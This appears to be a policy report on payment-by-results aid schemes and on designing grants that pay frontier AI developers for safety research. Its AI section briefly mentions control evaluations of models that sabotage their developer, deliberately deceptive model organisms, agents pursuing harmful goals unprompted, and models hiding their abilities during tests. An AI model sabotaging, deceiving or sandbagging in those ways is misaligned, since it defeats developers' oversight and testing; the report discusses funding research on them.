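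**What the tests could detect.** Even a fair comparison is noisy. Suppose a project tests 400 of its own girls and 400 control girls at the start and again at the end. If a girl's two scores have a correlation of 0.5, and similarities between girls at the same school double the variance, the standard error of the estimated effect is 0.1. The chance of reaching the target then depends on the project's true effect as follows:

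| True effect (standard deviations) | Chance of measuring 0.2 or more |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 16% |
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 84% |

Under this test, a useless project would rarely be rewarded, but a project that truly achieved the target would appear to miss it half the time. Halving the standard error would take four times as many girls. Griffiths and colleagues say the fund should have decided at the start how to judge success when a result was positive but not statistically significant.

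Charities also had some control over the evidence. Each project commissioned its own evaluation, and Clist, who saw the unpublished reports, judged that their quality varied. Several charities could not find a capable evaluator and collected the starting data themselves. According to DFID's *Girls Education Challenge Management Response*, an independent evaluator pooled the projects' findings and did its own research in communities served by the projects with the largest grants. This provided a check on the programme as a whole but could not establish whether each charity had earned its payment, because, as Coffey's *Lessons from Midline Evaluation* explains, the independent sample represented the combined target population of those projects.

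Payments originally depended on attendance as well as learning. Many charities struggled to collect attendance data, so the fund let them drop that measure, and most did. It also excused projects in fragile areas from using control groups after charities raised ethical, security and practical objections. Both concessions were sensible, but without a control group a project can earn credit for progress that would have happened anyway.

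The payments made charities concentrate on learning. One added a component because its original plan would not have met the targets for both reading and mathematics. Once they understood the test, some lowered their forecasts of how many girls they would reach. Competition had encouraged high forecasts, because the fund's early selection favoured bidders that promised to reach large numbers at a low cost per girl.

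The payments also made charities more cautious. One described the risk of losing the money as a "sword hanging over our heads", and fund staff told Griffiths and colleagues that projects avoided untested methods. Another charity said that if the rules had been clearer from the start, it would have chosen girls who could improve more quickly and easily. This is good evidence of a motive to cherry-pick, but the guidance seems to have come too late for that charity to act on it.

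The programme's own account, Girls' Education Challenge's *What we are learning*, reports that over 700,000 girls learned more, and that over 500,000 of them met their targets and did significantly better than their peers. These figures are encouraging for the projects, but they can't show what payment by results added. That would require comparing similar charities with similar budgets, only some of them paid by results. Tetra Tech's *Girls' Education Challenge Phase II* (2025), which reviews 12 years of evaluation, confirms that test data determined the payments in the first phase.

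### What the evidence reviews found

Researchers at the University of East Anglia counted how often studies had found that payment by results worked. For DFID, Duvendack, in *Semi-systematic review to understand Payments-by-Results mechanisms in developing countries* (2017), screened more than 5,000 records and kept 100 quantitative studies, 71 of them on health. The health studies that reported usable figures gave 61 estimates of whether payment had improved the rewarded result:

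| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Statistically significant | 30 | 4 |
| Not significant | 24 | 3 |

Of the 61 estimates, 30 were positive and significant. DFID's cover note calls this a majority, but it is just under half. It is still far more than the one or two that chance would produce if payment by results had no effect. Studies with weaker methods did not report more favourable results than the others. However, Duvendack suspects that researchers and journals publish successes more readily than failures. The count also ignores the size of each effect.

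A bigger problem is that many studies compare clinics that received money for results with clinics that received nothing extra, so the money alone might explain the difference. Diaconu and colleagues' 2021 review of 59 studies, which Dijkstra summarises, found that payment by results may slightly improve health when compared with ordinary care. When compared with other ways of helping clinics, it made little or no difference to health, though most of this evidence was weak.

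Clist's 2017 study covered 20 DFID programmes, using evaluations, annual reviews, internal notes and interviews. Few programmes had been rigorously evaluated by then, so his 2018 article focused on the eight with usable evidence, which together cost about £1.7 billion. He found a range of success and failure similar to that of other aid, and no sign that payment by results generally led to more innovation. Dijkstra's later review for a Swedish expert group selected 48 sources from 867 search results. It also found mixed results, and the few sources that examined cost-effectiveness had conflicting findings.

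The reviews differ on how common gaming is. Clist writes that most evaluations of DFID's programmes looked for gaming or cherry-picking, and that the vast majority found none. DFID ended one contract, for malaria vouchers in Tanzania, after suspicions of fraud. Dijkstra, who covers a wider literature, thinks studies probably under-report such effects because most quantitative ones never look for them. In a review of 117 health studies by Singh and colleagues (2021), seven studies reported gaming or misreporting and seven reported harm to work the schemes didn't pay for. These counts show that gaming happens, but not how often.

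### Where payment improved delivery

The best evidence of success comes from El Salvador. Donors offered Central American governments a bonus for improving health services in their poorest areas, and independent surveys measured the results. Dijkstra reports that Bernal and colleagues (2018) compared three groups of municipalities. Relative to those that relied on national funds, preventive services for mothers and children grew by 42% under results-based aid and by 20% under conventional aid. Other health services in the results-based municipalities also grew, so there was no sign that they were neglected. The government had hired more staff and invested in more facilities, but existing staff had not become more productive.

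In northern Uganda, non-profit clinics that DFID paid by results earned 50% of the available performance points, compared with 20% for clinics with conventional funding. The comparison is useful because both groups received aid, but they were in different regions and DFID had not assigned them at random. Nepal's Employment Fund raised non-farm employment by 15 to 16 percentage points. Its evaluators compared trainees with people who received no training, so the result may be due more to the training than to how DFID paid for it.

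Results-based payments have also failed in randomised trials. In Afghanistan, they produced no significant increase in services, and 23% of the programme's cost went on verification. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, clinic staff worked harder, as the donors had hoped, and cut fees to attract patients and earn more rewards. But fewer patients came, perhaps because people took the lower fees as a sign of poor care, and the clinics earned 42% less than the control group.

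### Clist's small and big versions

Clist argues that DFID mostly attached results payments to ordinary aid. In 2016 it had 19 programmes with some payment by results, worth £2.2 billion in total, but only about 30% of that money depended on results. Contracts were short, and recipients still needed DFID's approval to change their plans. Advocates of cash on delivery had proposed giving recipients a large reward for one good measure, several rounds of payment and the freedom to experiment, but none of the programmes combined all three.

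Clist advises donors to choose one of two consistent designs:

| | Small version | Big version |
|---|---|---|
| Money at stake | Little | A lot |
| Measure | Simple and fairly good | Excellent, and close to the real goal |
| Verification | Must be cheap | Can be expensive |
| Contract | Can be short | Long, with repeated payments on one measure |
| Recipient's freedom | Ordinary aid rules are tolerable | Must be able to change plans easily |
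| If the result is missing | Withholding money matters less | The donor must be able to withhold money |

The small version works mainly by drawing attention to one obstacle in a programme that is already well designed. The big version offers enough money to make a recipient search for better methods. Programmes between the two tend to have the drawbacks of both. A donor might pay for elaborate verification when the reward is too small to change anything, or offer a large reward to a recipient who has no freedom to change its methods.

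The Girls' Education Challenge shows how hard it is to keep to the small version of payment by results. Clist listed it as an example of that version in 2017, because only 10% of the money was at risk, but not in the 2018 article. Its control groups and repeated tests made measurement as expensive as in the big version. DFID wanted the resulting evidence about girls' learning anyway, so it would be unfair to attribute the whole cost to the payments.

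Evidence for the small version is mixed, and Clist found no example of the big one. He thinks supporters would be naive to respond that nobody has tried their idea properly, because the obstacles are ones that donors face with all aid. Donors find it hard to withhold money, commit for many years and give up control.

### What happened when companies were paid

Only two of the 20 programmes in Clist's 2017 table mainly paid companies, and both used prizes. Seven paid governments and 11 paid suppliers that he classes as non-governmental organisations. The Girls' Education Challenge gave grants to companies, but asked them for matching money instead of putting their payments at risk. DFID thought matching would achieve most of the same aims.

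Those companies still had to measure results. Coffey's *Strategic Partnerships Window Endline Policy Brief* (2017) reports that the satellite company Avanti and the broadcaster Discovery generally met their targets for school attendance where control schools had reliable records, but many control schools did not. Coca-Cola also met its target, but it measured attendance at its own training courses, which doesn't show whether the girls benefited. Griffiths and colleagues add that some organisations dropped out of this part of the fund, and that the strict evaluation had shocked them.

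Dijkstra found more promising results in water, energy and telecommunications, where donors pay companies to connect poor households. According to World Bank reports, 85% of 37 projects in water, energy and health that paid for outputs, such as new connections, met their objectives, compared with about 57% of 13 conventional projects in the same sectors. The comparison is small, and projects that promise a number of connections may have had easier objectives. In some projects, companies competed by asking for the lowest subsidy. One telecommunications project ended up needing no subsidy, which suggests that competition can reveal when a company would do the work without a grant.

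Payment by results suits these conditions because the company would not otherwise serve poor customers, and a connection is easy to count and close to the benefit the donor wants. An AI developer that has rejected a safety project would have similar motives, but it would seldom deliver anything as easy to count.

Even the number of connections can be an incomplete measure of success. In Zambia, a Swedish-funded programme paid four companies for each household or business they connected to off-grid electricity. By September 2019 they had made 145,000 connections and were on course to reach their target early. In a later survey of 626 customers, 83% said their quality of life had very much improved. But 36% had had trouble using the product or service, and 63% of those problems remained unsolved, so about 23% of those surveyed had an unsolved problem even though their connections counted towards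 the target. New equipment often has faults, so this isn't evidence of gaming, but a company paid for each connection earns nothing more by repairing it. The donor could hold back part of the payment until a later visit confirms that the electricity still works.

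## Outcome contracts with independent verification

A donor can pay for the difference a project makes if someone outside the project estimates what would have happened without it. Aid donors rarely do this. Dijkstra found that even quantitative studies of payment by results seldom use independently verified data. But a few contracts have tied large sums to such estimates, and some also tried to protect small charities from the risk of missing a target.

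### How a development impact bond works

Few charities can afford to wait for their money until someone has checked the result, so a development impact bond brings in an investor:

1. A donor, known as the outcome payer, agrees with the other parties on a result, how to measure it and how much to pay for it.
2. An investor gives a charity the money to do the work.
3. The charity does the work and may change its methods along the way.
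4. An independent evaluator measures the result.
5. The donor repays the investor, with a return if the result is good enough. If the project fails, the investor loses some or all of its money.

An impact bond isn't strictly a bond, because repayment depends on the result. The Brookings Institution's *What Can We Learn from the Results of the World's First Development* (2018) counted 113 impact bonds worldwide, of which only six were development impact bonds. The rest were social impact bonds, in which a government pays for the result.

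Two development impact bonds stand out because randomised trials determined most or much of the payment. The research organisation IDinsight ran both trials.

| | Educate Girls | Village Enterprise |
|---|---|---|
| Place and dates | Rajasthan, India, 2015–2018 | Kenya and Uganda, 2017–2022 |
| Money at risk | $270,000 from the UBS Optimus Foundation | $2.325 million from nine investors |
| Outcome payer | Children's Investment Fund Foundation | British and American aid agencies and an anonymous donor |
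| Results that earned payment | Learning (80%) and school enrolment (20%) | Household consumption and assets |
| Amount paid | About $414,000 | $4.28 million |
| Investors' annual return | 15% | 8.26% |

### Educate Girls

Educate Girls is an Indian charity that looks for out-of-school girls and persuades their families to enrol them. It also sends volunteers into government schools to teach boys and girls basic Hindi, English and mathematics. IDinsight's *Educate Girls Development Impact Bond Final Evaluation Report* (2018) covers 332 schools in 282 villages. IDinsight randomly chose which villages would get the programme and tested pupils in both groups of villages with a widely used Indian test of basic skills. Scores ran from 3 to 16, and a pupil could gain a level by, for example, moving from reading words to reading a paragraph.

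The payment depended on the total number of levels gained in the programme's schools, minus the total in the comparison schools. Suppose 20 pupils gain five levels each, and Educate Girls then enrols a girl who gains only two. The average gain falls from 5 to about 4.9, but the total rises from 100 to 102. Paying for the average would have given the charity a reason to avoid girls who had fallen behind.

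After three years, pupils in the programme's schools had gained an average of 1.08 more levels (0.31 standard deviations) than pupils in the comparison schools. The total difference was 8,940 levels, 60% above the target of 5,592. More than two-thirds of it came in the final year, after Educate Girls redesigned its curriculum and taught more often.

The target was originally 6,664 levels, but the group that managed the bond, which included Educate Girls, lowered it in the first year. *The Educate Girls DIB exceeded its goals* (Saldinger, 2018) reports that the partners had found the data behind the original targets unreliable. The total includes 1,221 levels gained by newly enrolled girls, for whom IDinsight had no equivalent group in the comparison villages. Without them, the difference was 7,719 levels, still 16% above the original target, so neither the lower target nor the missing comparison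 explains the success.

Keeping weak pupils away on the day of the test could have raised the scores, so IDinsight's staff also looked for absent pupils at home, sometimes more than once, and tested 26% of pupils there in the final round. Educate Girls had not expected these visits in the second year, and Saldinger reports that its results suffered. The charity responded by following up absent pupils and giving them extra help.

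A comparison group does less to prevent coaching. In the final year, Educate Girls added three rounds of its own testing, using the same test that determined the payment. Staff used the scores to decide who needed help, but the pupils probably also got more practice at the test than those in the comparison schools. Practice could account for some of the gain, but probably not all of it, because it would be hard to coach a child to subtract without teaching some arithmetic.

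The enrolment measure was weaker. Educate Girls enrolled 768 of the 837 eligible girls on its list, or 92%, against a target of 79%. IDinsight checked the list, then visited schools to inspect registers and ask head teachers to confirm the enrolments. To save money, the partners decided not to survey out-of-school girls in the comparison villages, so nobody knows how many would have enrolled anyway. IDinsight also notes that many of the newly enrolled girls later dropped out or moved away. Only a fifth of the payment depended on enrolment, which limited the effect of these weaknesses.

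The Children's Investment Fund Foundation repaid the $270,000 with a return of $144,000, a third of which went to Educate Girls. The charity had little to lose financially. GO Lab's *Educate Girls* quotes the charity's communications director as saying that its only risk was to its reputation.

The whole project cost about $1 million, and the evaluation cost nearly as much as the $270,000 invested in the work. IDinsight's chief executive, Neil Buddy Shah, told Saldinger that this ratio was unsustainable, but that a similar evaluation could measure a much larger project without costing much more. The same evaluation would have cost about 10% of a $2.7 million investment.

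The trial shows that the programme worked, but not that the bond made it work better than a grant would have. CIFF (2018), the foundation that paid, credits the contract with allowing Educate Girls to innovate and achieve more. Justin Sandefur, an economist at the Center for Global Development, doubted this. He told Saldinger that the gains were solid but not unprecedented, and that the partners already shared goals, which made the money "a bit of a charade". The improvement in the third year fits either view. Educate Girls might have worked harder because it risked missing the target, or it might have needed two years to learn how to teach well in a new district.

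### Village Enterprise

Village Enterprise is a charity that helps very poor people in East Africa start small businesses, usually in groups of three. It gives them training, a cash grant and a year of mentoring. Its ordinary grant was $50 per household, but some Kenyan households received $150.

*Village Enterprise Development Impact Bond Evaluation Findings* (Jimenez Gallardo, Kananu and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial in 482 villages, half of which got the programme. The charity had to list the poor households in each village before IDinsight randomly chose which villages would get the programme. It therefore gained nothing by listing only the most promising households, because the comparison villages would have had equally promising ones.

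IDinsight surveyed 9,888 households between six months and two and a half years after the programme ended. It found these effects:

| | Average gain per household | Increase | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly consumption | $9.88 | 6.3% | About $6.50 to $13.20 |
| Net assets | $40.49 | 5.8% | About $14 to $67 |

These averages cover everyone Village Enterprise invited, including the 4% who never received a grant, so the charity could not improve its result by leaving out people who refused or gave up.

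Village Enterprise's own estimate shows why an independent comparison is valuable. The charity had reported, from data collected before the pandemic, that participants' annual consumption and spending rose by 71%. It explains that this figure covered only people who completed the programme and did not subtract growth that would have happened anyway, and that people might answer its own interviewers too favourably. It also thinks the pandemic lowered the trial's result. The two figures cover different people and periods, so not all of the gap is error, but a donor that relied on the charity's figure would have greatly overestimated the gains it was paying for.

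### How the money followed the measurement

The donors gave their money to a trustee, which signed separate contracts with the charity, Village Enterprise, and the evaluator, IDinsight. IDinsight therefore did not depend on Village Enterprise for its fee, although Village Enterprise had helped draft the initial design of the trial.

The donors wanted to pay roughly $1 for each $1 of additional household income. They had already reimbursed the cash grants, so the formula subtracted those from the gains. Let *c* be the monthly gain in consumption, *m* the average number of months since households received their grants, and *a* the average grant. The gain up to the survey was then

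*cm* − *a* = $9.88 × 24.3 − $77.14,

or about $163 per household. The formula added the value of future gains, assuming that the monthly gain would last forever and discounting it at 10% a year. This came to about $1,185, for a total of about $1,348.

The donors never had to pay that much, because the contract capped this part of the payment at $265 per household and all payments at $4,280,618. Village Enterprise earned the maximum. About $1.14 million of this reimbursed the cash grants, so that portion depended only on proof that people had received them.

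*Village Enterprise Development Impact Bond* (2022), a case study for FCDO, the British ministry that replaced DFID, gives the donors' total budget as about $5.32 million. Of this, $1.04 million, or about 20%, did not go to Village Enterprise. It paid for the trial, final design work, a review of how the bond was run and the trustee's fees, so the trial alone took less than 20% of the budget.

### What COVID-19 did to the contract

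IDinsight had planned surveys in 2020 and 2021 but had to combine them into one, held between May and August 2021. It therefore measured the first four groups of households more than a year later than planned. A lockdown in Uganda then interrupted the work for seven weeks. To reduce contact, IDinsight shortened the interview from two and a half hours to one. In Kenya, it cut the number of consumption types it asked about from 222 to 41, chosen to cover about 85% of spending, and scaled up the answers.

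These changes made the measurement less precise, but they probably did not bias it badly, because IDinsight treated both sets of villages the same way. The pandemic may also have changed the programme's effect. Households that finished the programme in December 2019, just before the lockdowns, showed no clear gain in consumption or assets.

The contract had no clear procedure for such a crisis, so the parties renegotiated it. The donors guaranteed 60% of the cost of working with the first four groups, whatever the trial found. They also agreed to a more generous formula. Under the original one, the donors would treat the gain in consumption as permanent only if households kept assets worth as much as their grants. The average gain in assets was only $40, against an average grant of $77, so future gains would have been worth about $279 per household instead of $1,185.

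Jimenez Gallardo and colleagues calculate that Village Enterprise would have earned the maximum under either version of the formula. But the new version made the maximum much easier to reach. Given the gain in assets that IDinsight found, the charity would have needed to raise consumption by about $5.50 a month under the original formula. Under the new one, about $1.70 was enough, and any further improvement earned no additional payment.

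The anonymous donor complained to FCDO's evaluators that the reward was "no longer equivalent to the best estimate of impact" and that the investors' risk had fallen significantly. The arithmetic supports the complaint, but the donors had a good reason to help a charity through a disaster it could not control. Investors still received a return of $730,165, and some were uncomfortable with earning so much.

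### What the bond added, and what it cost

Village Enterprise had already been through a randomised trial in Uganda without a bond, which offers a rough comparison. Avnish Gungadurdoss, whose firm Instiglio designed both bonds, argues in Devex's *Development impact bond in Uganda, Kenya hits targets despite COVID-19* that having two trials helps show what the bond added. In Uganda, monthly consumption per household rose by about $3.94 in the earlier trial and by $3.87 under the bond. Village Enterprise says it beat its earlier result by 151%, but that figure compares the average for Uganda and Kenya with a trial held only in Uganda. The gain was much larger in Kenya, where households were also wealthier to begin with.

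The Ugandan figures give no evidence that the bond made the programme more effective, but they don't rule it out, because matching the earlier result may have been harder during a pandemic. Staff told FCDO's evaluators that the bond made them pay more attention to outcomes and adapt more quickly. The evaluators also found that it had drawn attention and resources away from the charity's ordinary programme, which served most of its participants. The trial could not detect that loss because it covered only villages in the bond's area.

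Grant, Ronicle and colleagues evaluated this bond and two others that Britain supported. They estimated that using a bond instead of a grant added between $1.8 million and $2.3 million to the cost, or 9% to 42% of a project's budget. The largest additional costs were investors' returns, verification and managing performance. They warned that these estimates were only indicative, and concluded that a well-designed grant or ordinary payment by results could achieve many of the same benefits. One person interviewed for USAID's *Pay for Results Case Study* likewise thought the agency should normally fund organisations directly.

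A fund for large AI developers could avoid the cost of investors' returns, because such companies can carry the risk themselves.

### Prizes for agricultural companies

AgResults comes closer to what a fund for AI developers might do, because it paid companies. Australia, Britain, Canada, the United States and the Gates Foundation set it up in 2012 to reward companies for solving problems that affected small farmers. The companies financed the work themselves and earned prize money only after someone had verified the results. The donors hired Abt Associates, an American research company, to evaluate the contests separately.

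The contest in Nigeria aimed to reduce aflatoxin, a poison that moulds produce in maize and that can cause liver cancer. Farmers can reduce it by spreading Aflasafe, a product containing harmless strains of the mould that crowd out the poisonous ones. AgResults paid companies and farmers' organisations $18.75 for each tonne of treated maize they collected from smallholders. Testers checked samples of the maize for the harmless strains, so a company could not earn the money just by handing out the product. Abt found that many more farmers used Aflasafe as a result, and that they earned more from their maize.

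The "prize" was less of a contest than its name suggests, because every company that delivered treated maize earned the same rate and one company's success did not reduce another's reward. Companies also had a commercial reason to take part, because some buyers, such as poultry-feed producers, would pay more for safer maize.

In Zambia, AgResults tried to create a market for maize rich in vitamin A, but ended the contest early because too few companies were interested. The maize is orange, and Zambians are used to white maize meal, so a company would have had to win over customers before it could earn much from sales or prizes. Independent verification doesn't help if companies don't think the prize is worth pursuing. The donors avoided paying for results that never came, but they lost time and the money they spent setting up the contest.

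### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product at a set price if it meets a specification. *Aid-Financed Mechanisms for Technology Development* (Robinson, Ritchie and Kenny, 2020) groups it with prizes as pull funding, and points out that the narrower the range of acceptable solutions, the less likely anyone is to produce one. A donor must therefore describe what it wants precisely enough to avoid buying something useless, without ruling out good products it had not imagined.

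In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. An existing vaccine, made for rich countries, did not cover some strains common in poor ones. To qualify, a new vaccine had to cover the strains behind at least 60% of serious infections in the target region, including three named strains. The World Health Organization checked each vaccine's quality and safety, and an independent committee decided whether it met the specification.

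Donors wanted 200 million doses a year, and a manufacturer that promised to supply a share of them could earn the same share of the $1.5 billion subsidy. GlaxoSmithKline and Pfizer each initially promised 30 million doses a year for ten years, or 15% of the total, so each could earn $225 million. The subsidy raised the price to $7 a dose for roughly the first fifth of the doses, and the companies could charge no more than $3.50 for the rest. The subsidy therefore rewarded supply as well as invention, and the companies bore the risk that their vaccines would fail the specification or that countries would not order them.

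*Advance Market Commitments: Insights from Theory and Experience* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reports that more than 150 million children in poor countries had received the vaccine, which saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Much of that benefit might have come without the commitment, because both companies' vaccines were in the last stages of development or already approved somewhere when the donors signed. Critics such as the sociologist Donald Light argued that the donors were overpaying for products that companies had already developed to sell in rich countries.

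Kremer and colleagues reply that the important question was how quickly companies would build enough capacity to supply poor countries. They compare the pneumococcal vaccine with a rotavirus vaccine, which protects against a cause of severe diarrhoea and had no such commitment. In poor countries, coverage of the pneumococcal vaccine caught up with the worldwide rate years sooner. This is reasonable evidence that the commitment helped, but it compares only two vaccines, which differed in their manufacturers, technology and production problems. Kremer had also helped to develop the idea of advance market commitments. Even with the subsidy, shortages delayed the vaccine's introduction in several countries.

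The commitment probably increased supply, though nobody has shown by how much or whether donors could have bought the same doses for less. It contributed little to the invention of the first two vaccines. The specification ensured that donors bought a suitable product, but they could not tell from it whether the company would have made the product anyway.

### Why these results were possible to buy

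In each case, the donors could describe what they wanted in enough detail to put in a contract before the work began: a reading level, a household's consumption, a tonne of treated maize or a vaccine's strains. They also expected results within a few years, soon enough for the money to affect decisions. The Village Enterprise contract put a value on gains after the survey, but only by assuming how long they would last.

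Independent verifiers, rather than the payees, measured the results. This was a stronger safeguard than anything in the Africa Enterprise Challenge Fund, which relied heavily on companies' own figures. It was still incomplete, because a payee can gain by negotiating how results determine payment. Educate Girls helped to decide its own target, and Village Enterprise took part in the talks that changed its formula.

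The two trials compared villages with and without the charities' programmes, so they could estimate what the charities had added. The maize tests and the vaccine specification established only that the companies had delivered what the donors wanted, not that the companies had needed the money to do it. Donors can run randomised trials only where they can find many similar villages, schools or households and withhold the programme from some of them.

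## What a competitive grant would change at AI developers

A fund that wants to pay a leading AI developer for results must first work out what the payment would change, because the company has plenty of money and already employs safety researchers. Donors to a charity that teaches poor children seldom need to ask whether the work would have gone ahead without them, because the charity has no profits to fund it. Most existing funders of AI safety research have avoided the problem by funding work outside the leading developers.

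### Who competes for safety grants now

The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced AI models, launched an AI safety fund called the "Challenge Fund" in March 2025, with a budget that the government put at £5 million. The institute's *Grants* asked for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding", which is the additionality test in brief. Only universities and non-profits could apply. According to the institute's *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund*, it received over a hundred applications in the first three months, for a budget that would cover 25 grants of the maximum size.

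The institute's larger Alignment Project funds research on making AI systems reliably act as people intend. It opened in summer 2025 with £15 million and grew as other governments, charities and companies joined. In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the first 60 grants, averaging about £450,000 each, and promised a second round that summer. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* later reported that applications were closed and that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely.

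Proposals to the Alignment Project had to pass all five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and capacity. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that its researchers helped shortlisted bidders improve their proposals but could not sit on the final panel. This separation reduces a risk that U4 identified in aid, where the fund manager who coaches bidders also knows the scoring in detail.

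AI companies and philanthropists pay for the AI Safety Fund, which has had more than $10 million for independent research since October 2023. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* names Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the forum's founding members. Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for technical safety research in 2025. Its *TAIS RFP* (2025) set detailed conditions for each topic. For control evaluations, which test whether a model trying to sabotage its developer would get caught, bidders had to include a strong "red team" to play the saboteur.

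Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme that aims to model and verify critical systems mathematically. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists mostly university teams. Some developers also run their own grant schemes. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers credits for the company's Tinker service to people who study the safety of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

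| Scheme | Size | Who can receive support | Selection | What triggers payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge Fund | £5 million; £50,000–£200,000 each | Universities and non-profits | Two stages | Milestone reports; paid monthly in arrears |
| Alignment Project | Over £27 million; £50,000–£1 million each | Universities, non-profits and, through some funders, companies | Two stages, with an independent panel | Milestone reports; paid monthly in arrears (companies may get investment instead) |
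| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million | Independent researchers | Rounds of grants | – |
| Coefficient Giving's 2025 call | – | Teams working on any of 21 topics | Conditions for each topic | – |
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Mostly university teams so far | Rolling applications for cybersecurity work | – |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Up to $50,000 each | Researchers studying open-weight models | Applications | Credits instead of cash |

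A dash marks a detail that the documents named above do not give.

The Alignment Project's rules admit companies but offer a leading developer very little. A company may receive venture capital instead of a grant, but the investor then takes a stake in it. British subsidy rules may exclude a company from a grant once it has received more than £315,000 in such subsidies over three years.

In practice, money goes from the developers to outside researchers. OpenAI announced $7.5 million for the Alignment Project in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, about a fifth of the project's total funding. Anthropic and Microsoft also back the project.

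None of the payment terms in the table depends on what the research achieves. The Alignment Project covers all of a grantee's eligible costs as long as the grantee delivers the work and the reports. A team that carefully tests an idea and finds that it fails gets the same money as one that succeeds. The Challenge Fund at first paid only when a project was complete, whether or not it had achieved its aim, but the institute soon switched to monthly payments to help small organisations with their cash flow.

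Coefficient Giving attached a stronger condition to its largest AI safety grant, for a new research organisation called Resolution. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of the grant depends on hiring success and computing needs. Those are inputs, so this grant doesn't test payment for outcomes either.

### What a grant is worth to a rich company

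*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary by Mowshowitz (2026), reviews the documents that Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. The company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. Its cash flow in the first half of the year was $3.9 billion, and it had committed to spend about $800 billion on computing. A £1 million grant from the Alignment Project would be about a hundred-thousandth of Anthropic's cash. The project's entire £27 million equals less than two days of the company's cash flow at its first-half rate.

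A small grant could still matter if the company was nearly willing to do the work without it, but the fund would have to find those cases. Suppose a developer's staff have 100 ideas for safety projects. Each would cost £10 million, and their value to the company is spread evenly between nothing and £20 million. The company will carry out 50 of them anyway. If the fund offers £1 million towards any project, another five become worthwhile. The company can truthfully say it is ready to start 55 projects, but only five depend on the grant.

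If the fund cannot tell which five, and picks from the 55 at random, it gets one additional project for every 11 grants:

| Grant per project | Projects the company would accept it for | Projects that need it | Cost to the fund of each additional project |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 million | 55 | 5 | £11 million |
| £5 million | 75 | 25 | £15 million |
| £10 million | 100 | 50 | £20 million |

Larger grants bring in more projects, but they also pay the company more for work it would have done anyway. In every row, the fund spends more on each additional project than the whole project costs. It would do better to pay the full £10 million to an outside team, if it could find one that was able to do the work and had no other funding. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a fund for rich companies would gain more from learning which projects those companies had rejected than from having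 a bigger budget.

A project's true cost to a company is what the company gives up, which may be more than it spends. Computing time is the obvious example, because Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need even more than it has already committed to buy. Suppose a project uses computing time that the developer bought for £1 million but could sell to customers for £3 million. A fund that covered only the £1 million would leave the company £2 million worse off, so the company would take part only if it valued the research at £2 million or more. The fund would therefore mainly attract projects that the company already valued highly.

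### What companies leave undone

A fund could improve its chances by choosing topics that companies neglect. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Fifty of them were on two topics, with 31 on making better use of human feedback in training and 19 on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model.

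The companies had good commercial reasons to study human feedback. The main technique trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Researchers first developed it to make AI safer, but it also made chatbots more helpful. Delaney and colleagues point out that there is no clear boundary between safety and capabilities research. A grant for this topic would probably have paid for work the companies wanted anyway, and might have produced a capability spillover, a gain in the models' general abilities.

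Delaney and colleagues also looked for topics with few papers and little prospect of stronger commercial incentives. They found three:

- **Multi-agent safety**, the study of risks that arise when AI systems interact, had no papers.
- **Model organisms of misalignment**, which are simple demonstrations of deception and similar behaviour that researchers can use to test remedies, had one paper.
- **Safety by design**, which includes attempts to prove mathematically that a system will behave in certain ways, had two papers.

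Methods for controlling models that may be working against their developer also had no papers. But Delaney and colleagues did not class these methods as neglected, a label they kept for topics where they did not expect companies' incentives to grow much. A fund should therefore consider both whether there is a gap in the published research and whether the company is likely to fill it without a grant.

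This count is more than two years old, and it missed any work the companies did not publish. A fund would need to repeat the count before each call for proposals and ask developers in confidence about unpublished work. Otherwise the fund might pay a university to rediscover what a company already knew.

### Publication, access and staff time

A grant might also change what a company does with research it has already paid for. Delaney and colleagues list several reasons companies keep safety research private. The research might help a competitor or a hostile government, or the staff might not want to write a paper.

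Suppose publishing a finished study would cost a developer £500,000 in staff time and lost advantage, and would be worth £5 million to everyone else. The developer did the research without a grant, but would publish it only if it were paid slightly more than £500,000. This could be one of the cheapest things a fund could buy. But a standing offer to pay for papers would give companies a reason to hold back work they would otherwise have published for nothing. Some findings should also stay private because they would help people defeat a safeguard.

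Outside researchers may need a company's models or records more than they need money. For example, Open Philanthropy suggested a project to search for real situations in which AI agents pursue harmful goals without being told to. It said the challenge would be finding enough records of what agents had done. Companies that run agents for many customers are the most likely to have them.

Sharing such records would cost a developer little, but it might expose customers' data or reveal something embarrassing, and a £1 million grant would be poor compensation for a scandal. A fund could instead pay outside researchers and ask the developer to give them access. It would still have to check that the access was new, because developers already give some away. For example, EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will provide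 up to £200 million in resources for a new British biosecurity laboratory.

Staff time is harder to buy. Suppose a grant pays for three experienced researchers for a year. The company cannot quickly hire three more, so it moves three people from other work. Safety research gains three person-years if they had been improving a product, but if they came from another safety team, the grant only changes which safety topic they work on. The grant's accounts would not show which of these had happened.

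A grant to a single company probably could not change some decisions. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company will not slow frontier development on its own, and that the whole industry would have to slow down together. Funding one developer's research would not remove the need for joint action.

### Relabelling and substitution

A company relabels when it submits existing work as new. Suppose a developer has already budgeted £2 million to study whether its models hide their abilities during tests. When a call for proposals opens, the team gives the project a new title, adds some milestones and wins a grant. The researchers do good work and report it honestly, but the developer would have paid for the same work without the grant.

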